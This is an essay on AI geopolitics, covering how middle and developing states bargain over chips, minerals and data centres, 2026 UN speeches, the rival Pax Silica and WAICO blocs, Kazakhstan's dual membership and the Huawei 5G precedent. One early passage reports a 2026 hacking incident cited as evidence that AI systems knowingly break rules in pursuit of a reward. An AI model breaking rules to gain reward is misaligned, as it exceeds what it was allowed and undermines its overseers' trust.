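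A government can act against a service that a company runs online. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. xAI tightened its restrictions that month, under pressure from them and several other governments. The harm was far smaller than that of a pandemic, but the case shows that governments with large markets can push an American company to strengthen its safeguards.

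*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models can undermine the safety it is meant to protect. It draws on earlier research suggesting that people who lose access to chips will look for ways round the controls, such as smuggling, cloud services or larger numbers of weaker chips. A government cut off from models would also have less reason to report problems to the countries that restricted its access.

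Cyberattacks often come from the leaders in AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations around the world. Accidents can also begin in leading companies. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. A treaty with every developing country would not have prevented either case.

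But the damage can occur in any country. Around the beginning of December 2026, Canada reported unauthorised activity on its networks that apparently involved AI tools, according to an EconoTimes headline. Poor defences in one country can also expose others. In 2017, before today's AI tools existed, Russian military hackers hid malicious code, known as NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies in many countries, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

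Third states therefore matter more for defence than for prevention. Because open models lag in cyber capabilities, governments have roughly six to seven months to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model capable of exploiting them. A hospital network or central bank that is not repaired in time also puts its country's neighbours and trading partners at risk.

### Military AI

Capri describes the United States and China as building up drone swarms and combat robots, each out of fear of the other. But neither controls the spread of such weapons. In 2021, United Nations investigators reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone, in 2020. They said it could attack without a data link to its operator, but they did not establish that it had chosen any targets by itself. A middle power had made a weapon that was then used in a developing country. More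 recently, Ukraine has used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target when Russian jamming cuts the signal.

An agreement on large data centres would not limit such weapons, because a drone can carry the chip it needs. Most of the harm builds up over many wars, but with nuclear weapons a single mistaken launch could cause a catastrophe.

The view that only the United States and China matter is weakest on nuclear weapons, because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states are other countries. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground to a rival. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if its leaders were dead. An enemy could also manipulate AI systems, and officials may trust them too much in a crisis. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans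 should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not bind India or Pakistan.

### Staying outside an agreement

Governments have so far coordinated on frontier AI mostly through statements of intent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed. A small state that ignores such a text does little harm to itself or to other countries. The most prominent refusal came from the United States, a leader in AI, which declined at the Paris summit in February 2025 to sign a declaration on AI that China and dozens of other countries supported. The United Kingdom, a middle power, also declined.

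If governments agreed to slow frontier development, companies would have a reason to move to places outside the agreement, much as shipowners register their vessels in countries with light rules. For now, they would struggle to make much progress there because they would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and its partners control the supply.

That protection may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many actors can build something dangerous, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse".

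An agreement can therefore begin with the leaders and a few hosts, but it will need more members over time. A state is probably easier to recruit before it can build a dangerous system than afterwards, when it would have something to give up.

### Does the rivalry itself add to the risk?

A contest between blocs may also make the leading states' own AI systems more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence leaves less time to learn how to control it and diverts money and researchers from that work. Secrecy makes public debate harder. Officials who fear losing may accept risks they would otherwise reject.

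The rivalry can block the exchange of safety information too, although rivals have shared such information before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from avoiding an accident and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

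AI safety research is harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful, so a method shared for safety may strengthen a rival. Tests for knowledge of biological weapons can reveal dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements are safer subjects for cooperation.

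Despite the rivalry, American and Chinese researchers still worked together more than those of any other two countries when they wrote, and China had been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. The two governments had much less contact, with one dedicated dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024.

Third states can also lose access to AI models, as they did for a time in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence to provide Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person in the world. Taken literally, this requirement covers a safety tester in Tokyo as well as a spy. A government that cannot examine a model will find it harder to prepare for attacks that use it.

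The main counter-argument is that a clear American lead gives developers time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A developer that is far ahead can use some of its lead for extra safety work, while one level with its rival may feel unable to stop. A clear lead could also let Washington negotiate global safety rules from a position of strength. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, likewise think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

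The hardware figures make such a lead plausible. David Feith, who advocates American dominance in AI, cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

But a lead in chips does not guarantee time for safety work. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a long pause would use up the lead. American companies also race one another, and a lead over China does not protect OpenAI from competition with Google. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use a lead to improve safety at all.

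Katzke and Futerman also argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, as supporters of a race assume, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. They object only to a race for superintelligence, not to a general technological lead. They think each country would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. Capri is more pessimistic about military AI. He calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does.

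If Katzke and Futerman are right, reliable proof that the other side is holding back could prevent a race between the United States and China. Some of that proof would have to come from third states, because an agreement would fail if either country could secretly rent compute in Johor or Abu Dhabi. Supporters of an American lead also need those places inspected, to keep chips from China. A host loyal to Washington is ideal for that purpose, but an agreement on mutual restraint would require Beijing to believe the inspectors too. Beijing would have less reason to trust a host that had promised the United States to stay out of Chinese initiatives.

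## What do middle and developing states want from AI?

Most governments outside the United States and China want affordable access to good AI and a say in the rules for it. They disagree much more about how dangerous AI is. What a government asks for, and how likely it is to get it, depends largely on what it can offer in return.

### What different states have to trade

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are in the strongest position, because nobody can make advanced AI chips without their companies. The industry needs Dutch machines, Korean memory and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for patterning chips that is made mostly by Japanese companies. These three governments want secure access to American models, but they also want their companies to keep selling to China. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went there in 2024, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran,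 2026). All three governments fear that American controls will end their companies' sales to China and that China will retaliate if they comply.

Middle powers' leverage is awkward to use. ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made by its subsidiary in San Diego, so the Dutch government could hardly cut off American customers without putting production of the machines at risk. A country can also lose a valuable company before recognizing its value. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

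The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital, energy and room for data centres, but they make no advanced chips. They want to host so much AI that the United States has a reason to keep supplying them. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. In Chatham House's account, the UAE gave up hope of full technological independence in return for privileged access. A Gulf state's greatest danger is that the United States stops licensing chips, since a data centre without new chips soon falls behind.

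Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests a more explicit bargain, in which a country builds secure data centres for a frontier company in return for guaranteed access to the company's models. The deal would also strengthen the company's position in disputes with the US government. That could lead the government to block the deal by refusing to allow the export of the chips it requires.

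Mineral suppliers have less control over AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo) mines most of the world's cobalt, Indonesia more than half of its nickel and Chile nearly a quarter of its copper. These countries want to process more of their ore at home, and they have some power to insist on it. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese companies built smelters there, which brought industry but also made Indonesia more dependent on China. DR Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October. The price of cobalt more than doubled within the year, but DR Congo did not gain an electronics industry.

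These minerals are also only loosely connected to AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries and most nickel into stainless steel, while data centres use only a small share of the world's copper. DR Congo's tantalum, a metal used in capacitors on circuit boards, matters more directly to computing. Much of it comes from the east of the country, where armed groups fight over the mines. allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo* (2026) reports that Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly against demand for "blood-stained minerals". She was speaking about the shift to clean energy, but buyers of AI hardware add to the same demand.

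Together, India and Brazil can offer about a billion internet users, as well as engineers and data in languages that American and Chinese companies want to serve. Both would like models suited to their own languages and laws. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* says such countries fear becoming "data mines, testing grounds, or surveillance customers" for somebody else's plans. In its hypothetical example, a Latin American government buys cameras, facial recognition and policing software on credit from a foreign consortium. When citizens ask about false matches, officials reply that the code is a trade secret. If the government challenged the supplier, it would risk losing its loan, technical support and future updates.

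A country with a large market can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. Forethought argues that heavy use of frontier AI also protects a country, because cutting it off would cost the companies more. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep supplying the country, but it is less effective against the US government, which ordered the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models. Such an order also does more harm when a country's hospitals and banks rely more on the model.

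Low-income states with little compute need cheaper things, such as electricity, internet connections, training and models that run on modest hardware. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) writes that choosing a model is a practical question of "affordability, access, and agency" for African developers. Munga argues that Washington is concentrating on the frontier and missing a second race to get AI into wide use.

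It is unclear how much these states could gain from AI. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that, under the right conditions, AI would make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger after ten years, which is roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. A finance minister would take large risks to get AI quickly if she believed the World Bank, but might spend the money on roads if she believed the IMF.

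Poor countries bargain mainly with their votes. At the UN General Assembly, Malawi's vote counts as much as India's, and a country that wants its AI rules to look universal needs many votes. A single vote gives a country little leverage, though, so these governments do best when they negotiate together.

Some states belong to more than one of these types. Indonesia has both nickel and a large market. Malaysia's main asset is its data centres, but its foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the UN General Assembly that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He complained that host countries supply water, energy and land while most of the profits go elsewhere.

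### What governments said at the United Nations

Hasan was one of many people who spoke about AI at the UN meetings in New York in September 2026. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said 128 delegations had raised the subject, up from five in 2022. Several AI safety breaches had made news shortly before the meetings.

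The speakers disagreed widely about how to handle AI's dangers. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance and to limit the liability of companies that work with AI agents, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, which he said was long overdue. Finland and Norway, with the support of 22 leaders, launched an appeal for independent evaluation and for testing models before release.

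Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, objected to putting AI's risks first when he delivered President Bola Tinubu's address to the UN General Assembly. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said, adding that much of the anxiety about AI comes from distrust among countries. *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison fits deliberate misuse but leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI systems, since a knife cannot act on its own. Nigeria does take some threats seriously, and Shettima also warned that cyberattacks exploit the gaps between countries' responses.

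Pakistan took a position between these. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, or deliberately slow its development, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing gaps will widen and safety will become a reason to exclude people from technology. Dar also wanted humans to be able to limit how fast AI systems gain abilities, and called for restraint in military AI.

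Whether pacing amounts to gatekeeping depends on what the rules restrict. A ceiling on the most capable systems would bind American and Chinese developers first and give other countries time to catch up. Limits on who may buy chips or use finished models would be the gatekeeping Dar fears. The restrictions other countries have faced so far, including the June cut-off and the American licensing rule of November, have mostly limited buyers and users. A government that proposes a slowdown will therefore have to show that its own companies would slow down too.

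Middle powers also suspect American motives when Americans warn them that superintelligence is near. In *The Delhi Gap*, Leicht expects that they would point to money as the reason they reject this message, because frontier companies want customers for expensive models and the US government wants the world to depend on American technology. He also cites the writer Dean Ball's explanation that other countries want to free themselves from American dominance. Both explanations could be true, and neither is evidence about whether the warnings are correct. But they suggest that warnings from an American company or official will persuade few of these governments, particularly when a sales offer comes with them.

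Governments agreed much more on wanting access to AI and a say in how it is governed. DR Congo's Suminwa said "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and supported the new UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a proposed capacity-building fund. She linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including her country's cobalt. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked AI to minerals, asking for a role in writing the rules and for more African minerals to be processed in Africa. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

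Barbados made the broadest claim to a say in AI rules. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that because AI will affect every state, it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados has no chips or minerals to withhold, so this principle would give it influence that it could not get by bargaining. It would also slow any agreement, since nearly 200 governments could object.

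India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, put more weight on national freedom. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," he said, with its own models and ways of using them. He also warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias, and said the world was well on its way to having many centres of power, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). India's position would be hard to combine with strict common rules, because if every country may build whatever models its goals require, a limit on dangerous models needs each government's consent.

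Richer states made offers as well as requests. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits of AI. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, recommended the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles Japan had already launched with other governments. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was the clearest exception to the agreement that states should have a say in governing AI, because he objected to giving any government power over what others may create.

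Speeches at the UN commit governments to little, and states that agree on wanting access to AI ask for quite different things. Bangladesh wants affordable technology, while India wants to build its own. Malaysia asks for a part in inventing AI, and DR Congo asks for a better return on its mines. A single offer, such as free use of an American model, would satisfy some of these governments but not others.

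### How the value of each asset could change

The value of what each state holds also depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on whether progress at the frontier is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium" is large or small. The frontier premium is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

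In the scenario called Chokepoint World, AI improves quickly and the gap between the leading models and the rest is large. More compute brings dramatic gains, and American export controls preserve the US lead in chips. Developers also learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. As models gain cyber and military abilities, national security agencies press for tighter limits on who can use them, and only some countries have the best AI. The June cut-off was an early sign of this. An ally's best protection is a place in the supply chain, or some other tie that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

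The names of the other three scenarios suggest how they fit the two variables. Tiered Access suits slow progress with a large gap, when governments have time to negotiate for different levels of access. Transform or Die suits fast progress with a small gap, when powerful AI is available everywhere and countries that reorganise their economies too slowly fall behind. Adopt for Advantage suits slow progress with a small gap, when the countries that put widely available AI to good use would gain most.

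Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips are more valuable as bargaining assets when the best AI models are far ahead of cheap ones. Aـsmall gap helps countries such as Bangladesh or Malawi, which could use cheap models almost as good as the best. Gulf data centres are useful in either case, since even free models need chips and electricity. But a country can trade them for privileged access to the best models only while that access is worth having.

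It is hard to tell which scenario is closest today. The best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four months, and the faster the frontier moves, the greater the difference in ability that lag represents. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, so a country's health ministry might do well with an open model while its cyber defence agency badly needs access to a closed one.

Winter-Levy concludes that control of a chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the scenarios that threaten middle powers most. Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s shows how well a bet on gaining such control can turn out. But Taiwan is a success picked in hindsight, and most countries cannot afford many failed attempts to repeat it.

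### Four strategies and their costs

Chatham House's paper treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and sets out four strategies a middle power could use to gain more control within that dependence.

A country can *specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done. Chatham House advises governments to look for a niche where they already have industrial strength, concentrate money on one or two areas and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. They can then trade what they make for guaranteed access to models or compute. This is difficult because a government must guess years ahead what AI developers will need.

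To *align* is to commit fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for access, security and lower costs. This is quick and spares the country the expense of developing its own systems. But the country loses access to the rival's technology and markets, and is vulnerable if its patron's priorities change. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It recommends that countries that align have a written agreement on when either side may suspend the arrangement, and enough local experts to test foreign systems and replace them if necessary.

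Countries that *share* pool their money, rules and purchasing power. The European Union has joint supercomputers and a common AI law, though its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. Sharing works best among governments that trust one another and face the same threats, so small groups may manage it more easily than large ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that middle powers can together preserve a freedom of choice that none could keep alone.

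A country can also *hedge* by combining technology from several suppliers and building its own where independence matters most. Open-weight models make this easier. The government still needs experts who can join the parts, and purchasing rules that stop any supplier from locking it in. A country that hedges may also attract suspicion from every side. Chatham House thinks hedging suits rich, technically skilled countries such as Japan and Singapore.

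Japan's hedging is limited, however. Chatham House describes Japan as using Nvidia chips, American cloud services, and Japanese telecoms companies and language models, so the only foreign suppliers listed are American. Japan and Singapore also both belong to Pax Silica. Washington could easily accept this kind of hedging, which protects a country against the failure of one supplier. Kazakhstan hedges more fully by belonging to both blocs, and the American exclusivity condition would end its dual membership.

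The poorest states mostly lack the industry or experts needed to specialise or hedge, so their remaining options are to align with a patron or share costs with neighbours.

### South Korea, Singapore and India between the powers

Tran examines how three middle powers have used their position between Washington and Beijing. She calls them "technological swing states", meaning states with real technical ability and enough flexibility to work with both powers. She makes a structured comparison of the three cases, using process tracing to follow the steps that led from a state's position to an outcome. She uses terms from network theory to describe where each country stands but does not build a formal model or measure influence.

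Her argument begins with the opacity of AI. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and companies and governments have reasons to keep their systems secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules rather than on understanding the model. A country whose audits others trust can gain influence even if it builds no frontier models. Governments also have a reason to put off commitments they could not easily reverse, because they don't know who will win the technology contest.

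In Tran's account, South Korea delays and hedges. After the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to rearrange investments worth billions of dollars. Each superpower also had reason not to press South Korea too hard, since that might drive it towards the other.

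Singapore aligns with different partners on different subjects. Its strengths are data centres, undersea cables, cyber security and rule-making, and it can change partners in these areas more easily than South Korea can move a chip factory. It published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, which industry groups have used as a template. Tran credits Singapore with connecting international standards to the rules of its Southeast Asian neighbours.

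India's influence comes from changing the focus of the discussion. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and similar language appeared in later negotiations. India can do this because it belongs to American-led technology groups and also speaks for much of the developing world.

The evidence is better for South Korea's waivers than for the wider claim about influence. Tran can trace how Seoul got the waivers, but it is harder to show that India's phrases changed what any government did. She chose three fairly successful countries and acknowledges leaving out others, such as Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE. Without cases of similar states that tried the same approach and failed, the study cannot show how often it works. Tran also does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies in advance.

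Some of the gains did not last. Tran counts South Korea's place in the most trusted tier of a US chip-export framework in early 2025 as an achievement, but the Trump administration scrapped the framework that May. Later in 2025, Washington replaced the Korean factories' open-ended waivers with yearly approvals. Singapore's reputation for careful regulation did not exempt it from the November 2026 licensing rule. All three states have joined Pax Silica, so they now have less room to maneuver between the powers than Tran describes.

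Tran's point about trusted audits could still matter for safety agreements, which need inspectors that both the United States and China trust. Singapore is a natural candidate for that role, but Tran gives no example of the two governments accepting a third country's certificate for a frontier model.

### Which side people say they would choose

Surveys give some idea of which side people in these regions would choose if they had to. Every year, ISEAS asks about 2,000 Southeast Asians in government, business, universities, the media and civil society whether they would choose China or the United States. In 2024, 50.5% chose China and 49.5% the United States. In 2025, 52.3% chose the United States.

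Despite these near-ties, countries differed widely. In 2025 about seven in ten respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China, while almost three quarters in Vietnam and 86% in the Philippines chose the United States. In 2026 support for the United States fell by about ten points in the Philippines, one of Washington's most dependable partners, though it remained a large majority.

The question forces a choice that most respondents would rather avoid. When ISEAS asked in 2024 how ASEAN should deal with the rivalry, only 8% said ASEAN had to pick one of the two powers. Far more wanted it to strengthen its unity or continue not taking sides. The respondents are also professionals rather than a sample of the public, and ISEAS asks them about general alignment, which may differ from their choice of AI.

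In Afrobarometer's surveys of ordinary citizens in 34 African countries between 2019 and 2021, 63% said that China had a positive influence on their country and 60% said the same of the United States. Asked which country was the best model for development, 33% named the United States and 22% named China. These surveys predate ChatGPT and the present blocs, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they show that many people thought well of both powers at once. If Munga is right about how African developers choose AI models, a developer in Nairobi who admires the United States will still use a Chinese model when it is cheaper and good enough.

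## Does telling countries to choose a side work?

The State Department was drafting a letter telling 35 partner governments not to join both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post on 14 August 2026. In the draft, officials wrote that signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* was a "commitment" and that a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Without naming China, they added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." One official told Reuters anonymously that the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

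Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) had already described Washington and large American technology companies as trying to force other countries to choose a side.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. In October the department took a similar but more loosely worded line in public. Fortune reported that the department objected to Pax Silica members "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, whereas the August draft had objected to membership itself. Under the October wording, a government could sign WAICO's treaty, send a junior diplomat to its meetings and argue that it was not substantively engaged.

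### Has Kazakhstan paid a price?

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and WAICO three weeks apart, and in late October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

Kazakhstan had reasons to want both. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models are built on open weights from Meta. China is a neighbour and one of its largest trading partners, and gave it prominence it would struggle to find elsewhere. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general.

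Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* cites reports that Kazakhstan's government is being asked to choose a side, but the country has suffered no publicly known penalty and its American-linked projects have continued. On 2 October, Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement on a data centre with a local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. RUSI reports that the country's AI minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027 and eventually to run 100,000 chips.

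Washington could still penalise countries quietly. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was delayed while the country waited for an American export licence, and US officials could let the next application sit for months without mentioning WAICO.

A newer agreement may also leave Kazakhstan out. In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They promised to do more to keep sensitive AI technology from hostile actors, and they plan to set up working groups. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) lists nine of the ten signatories, including South Korea, Japan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not Kazakhstan. Most other Pax Silica members had not signed by then either, so this is weak evidence that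 Kazakhstan is being punished. The declaration may be the start of a smaller group for the partners Washington trusts most.

The United States also has reasons not to expel Kazakhstan. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. One of its companies plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. Pax Silica exists partly to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals, and driving away a large alternative supplier would not help.

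Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist interviewed for *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026), doubts that Kazakhstan will give up AI cooperation with China. He thinks much depends on how far Washington is prepared to go.

### Did the threat help WAICO to grow?

WAICO grew from 29 signatories on 16 July to 38 by mid-August, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The number then seems to have levelled off. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) still reported 38 founding members on 10 November, though the total could now be higher if "founding member" is a closed category.

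The early growth was probably not a backlash against American pressure, although it looks like one. Stanciuc's article appeared only five days after the Reuters report. Governments usually take longer than that to approve joining an international organisation, so most of the nine newcomers had probably decided before they heard of the letter. Membership also requires little of members, and China was recruiting hard. Nobody knows how many governments would have joined if Washington had said nothing.

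The later pause does not show that the threat worked either, because many of the countries most interested in WAICO would have joined in the first weeks whatever Washington did.

By late October, 24 of Pax Silica's 25 signatories had stayed out of WAICO, as the United States wants. But most of them are close American allies that would probably have stayed out anyway. Singapore would be a better test, because it says it is considering joining WAICO, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). If Singapore joined after the October statement, it would suggest that even a government with a lot to lose did not take the threat very seriously.

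### The case for exclusivity

American officials worry that a partner in both groups could leak what it learns from joint work on sensitive technology. A government with close ties to Beijing might do so willingly or under pressure. Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, has said that Washington recognizes the risks of spreading technology even as it seeks more partners, according to New Kerala's *US Shifts AI Strategy*.

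Some members could also free ride on shared controls. Suppose Japanese companies give up sales to China to comply, while another member takes American investment and fills the Chinese orders they turned down. If that member faces no consequences, Japanese companies will ask why they should keep complying.

Exclusivity may also be necessary because some joint measures work only if nearly everyone takes part. According to Gizmodo, Helberg wants partners to "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", its programme of building infrastructure abroad, by refusing to sell China ports, major roads and logistics corridors. If one member on a trade route sells its port, the others' refusals achieve much less. Similarly, one compromised component can undermine the rest of a supply chain that is meant to exclude Chinese suppliers.

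The argument about free riding is the strongest of these. The argument about leaks applies well to joint projects but is a weak reason to ban membership of WAICO, whose treaty has few reported duties and no known requirement to hand over technology. The chips that reached China illegally went through the ports and companies of several countries, including Singapore, which was in Pax Silica and outside WAICO. A rule about what countries do with chips, rather than which organisations they join, would deal with that problem.

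The Times of Central Asia calls Washington's concern understandable but suggests a similar test, asking what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects particular Pax Silica projects.

### The case against it

Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued after the leak that the letter might hurt the United States more than it helped. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* summarises her view that the world sees one side using supply chains as weapons while the other promotes open technology. She added that alliances are not permanent and that incentives change.

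Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, supports Pax Silica and calls it "overdue". But he doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the United States and China, according to GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026). Many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and an ultimatum gives them another reason to worry.

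China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Beijing can sound more relaxed than Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that China needs to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a powerful network of allies. But China is less open than it sounds, since it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

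Requiring partners to choose a side would also harm AI safety. If every American partner left WAICO, the organisation would lose the members most likely to press China on testing and accident reporting, and its technical standards would probably follow Chinese practice more closely.

Earlier attempts to make countries choose a side are better evidence than a few months of events in 2026, which can't prove either position.

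### The campaign against Huawei

From 2018, the United States pressed other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. American officials warned that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment for spying or sabotage, and told allies that the United States might share less intelligence with them if they installed it.

To show who complied, the table covers the 17 G20 countries other than the United States and China. It groups them by their income in 2020 and by whether they had a defence treaty with the United States, through NATO or in the Pacific. It counts a country as having excluded Huawei if, by the end of 2024, it had barred the company's equipment from all or important parts of its 5G networks or was phasing it out of them, whether formally or in practice.

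| | Excluded Huawei | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| High-income allies | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | Italy, South Korea |
| High-income, no treaty | None | Saudi Arabia |
| Middle-income ally | None | Türkiye |
| Middle-income, no treaty | India | Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, South Africa |

Six of the eight rich allies excluded Huawei, compared with one of the other nine countries. Some cases are borderline. Germany agreed only in 2024 to remove Huawei equipment from the core of its networks by the end of 2026, and it let Huawei antennas stay. Italy had no general ban but blocked or restricted particular contracts.

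The count also overstates what American pressure achieved. Australia banned Huawei early because its own security agencies were worried, and urged Washington to take the problem seriously. India left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, the year after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. Russia was never likely to follow American advice.

Outside the G20, the pattern was much the same. In June 2023 the European Commission said that only 10 of the EU's 27 members had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. Hungary, a NATO member, welcomed Huawei. The Philippines and Thailand, both middle-income treaty allies, let their operators use Huawei equipment. No African government banned the company, which had built much of the continent's existing 4G network, often with loans from Chinese state banks. Costa Rica, a middle-income country with no army, did restrict such suppliers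 in 2023.

Britain's decision shows how American pressure worked where it succeeded. In January 2020 the British government defied American warnings and allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May, the United States changed its export rules so that Huawei could no longer buy chips made with American tools. British security officials concluded that they could not be confident in Huawei equipment built with replacement chips. In July the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027, which was expected to cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years.

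Months of warnings had failed to change Britain's policy. It changed after the United States made Huawei's product worse.

Poorer countries had less reason to follow. They could not afford to replace Huawei, and no American company sold a complete 5G network. In 2020, American officials offered Brazil financing to buy from other suppliers. Brazil still let Huawei supply its commercial networks but planned a separate network for the government.

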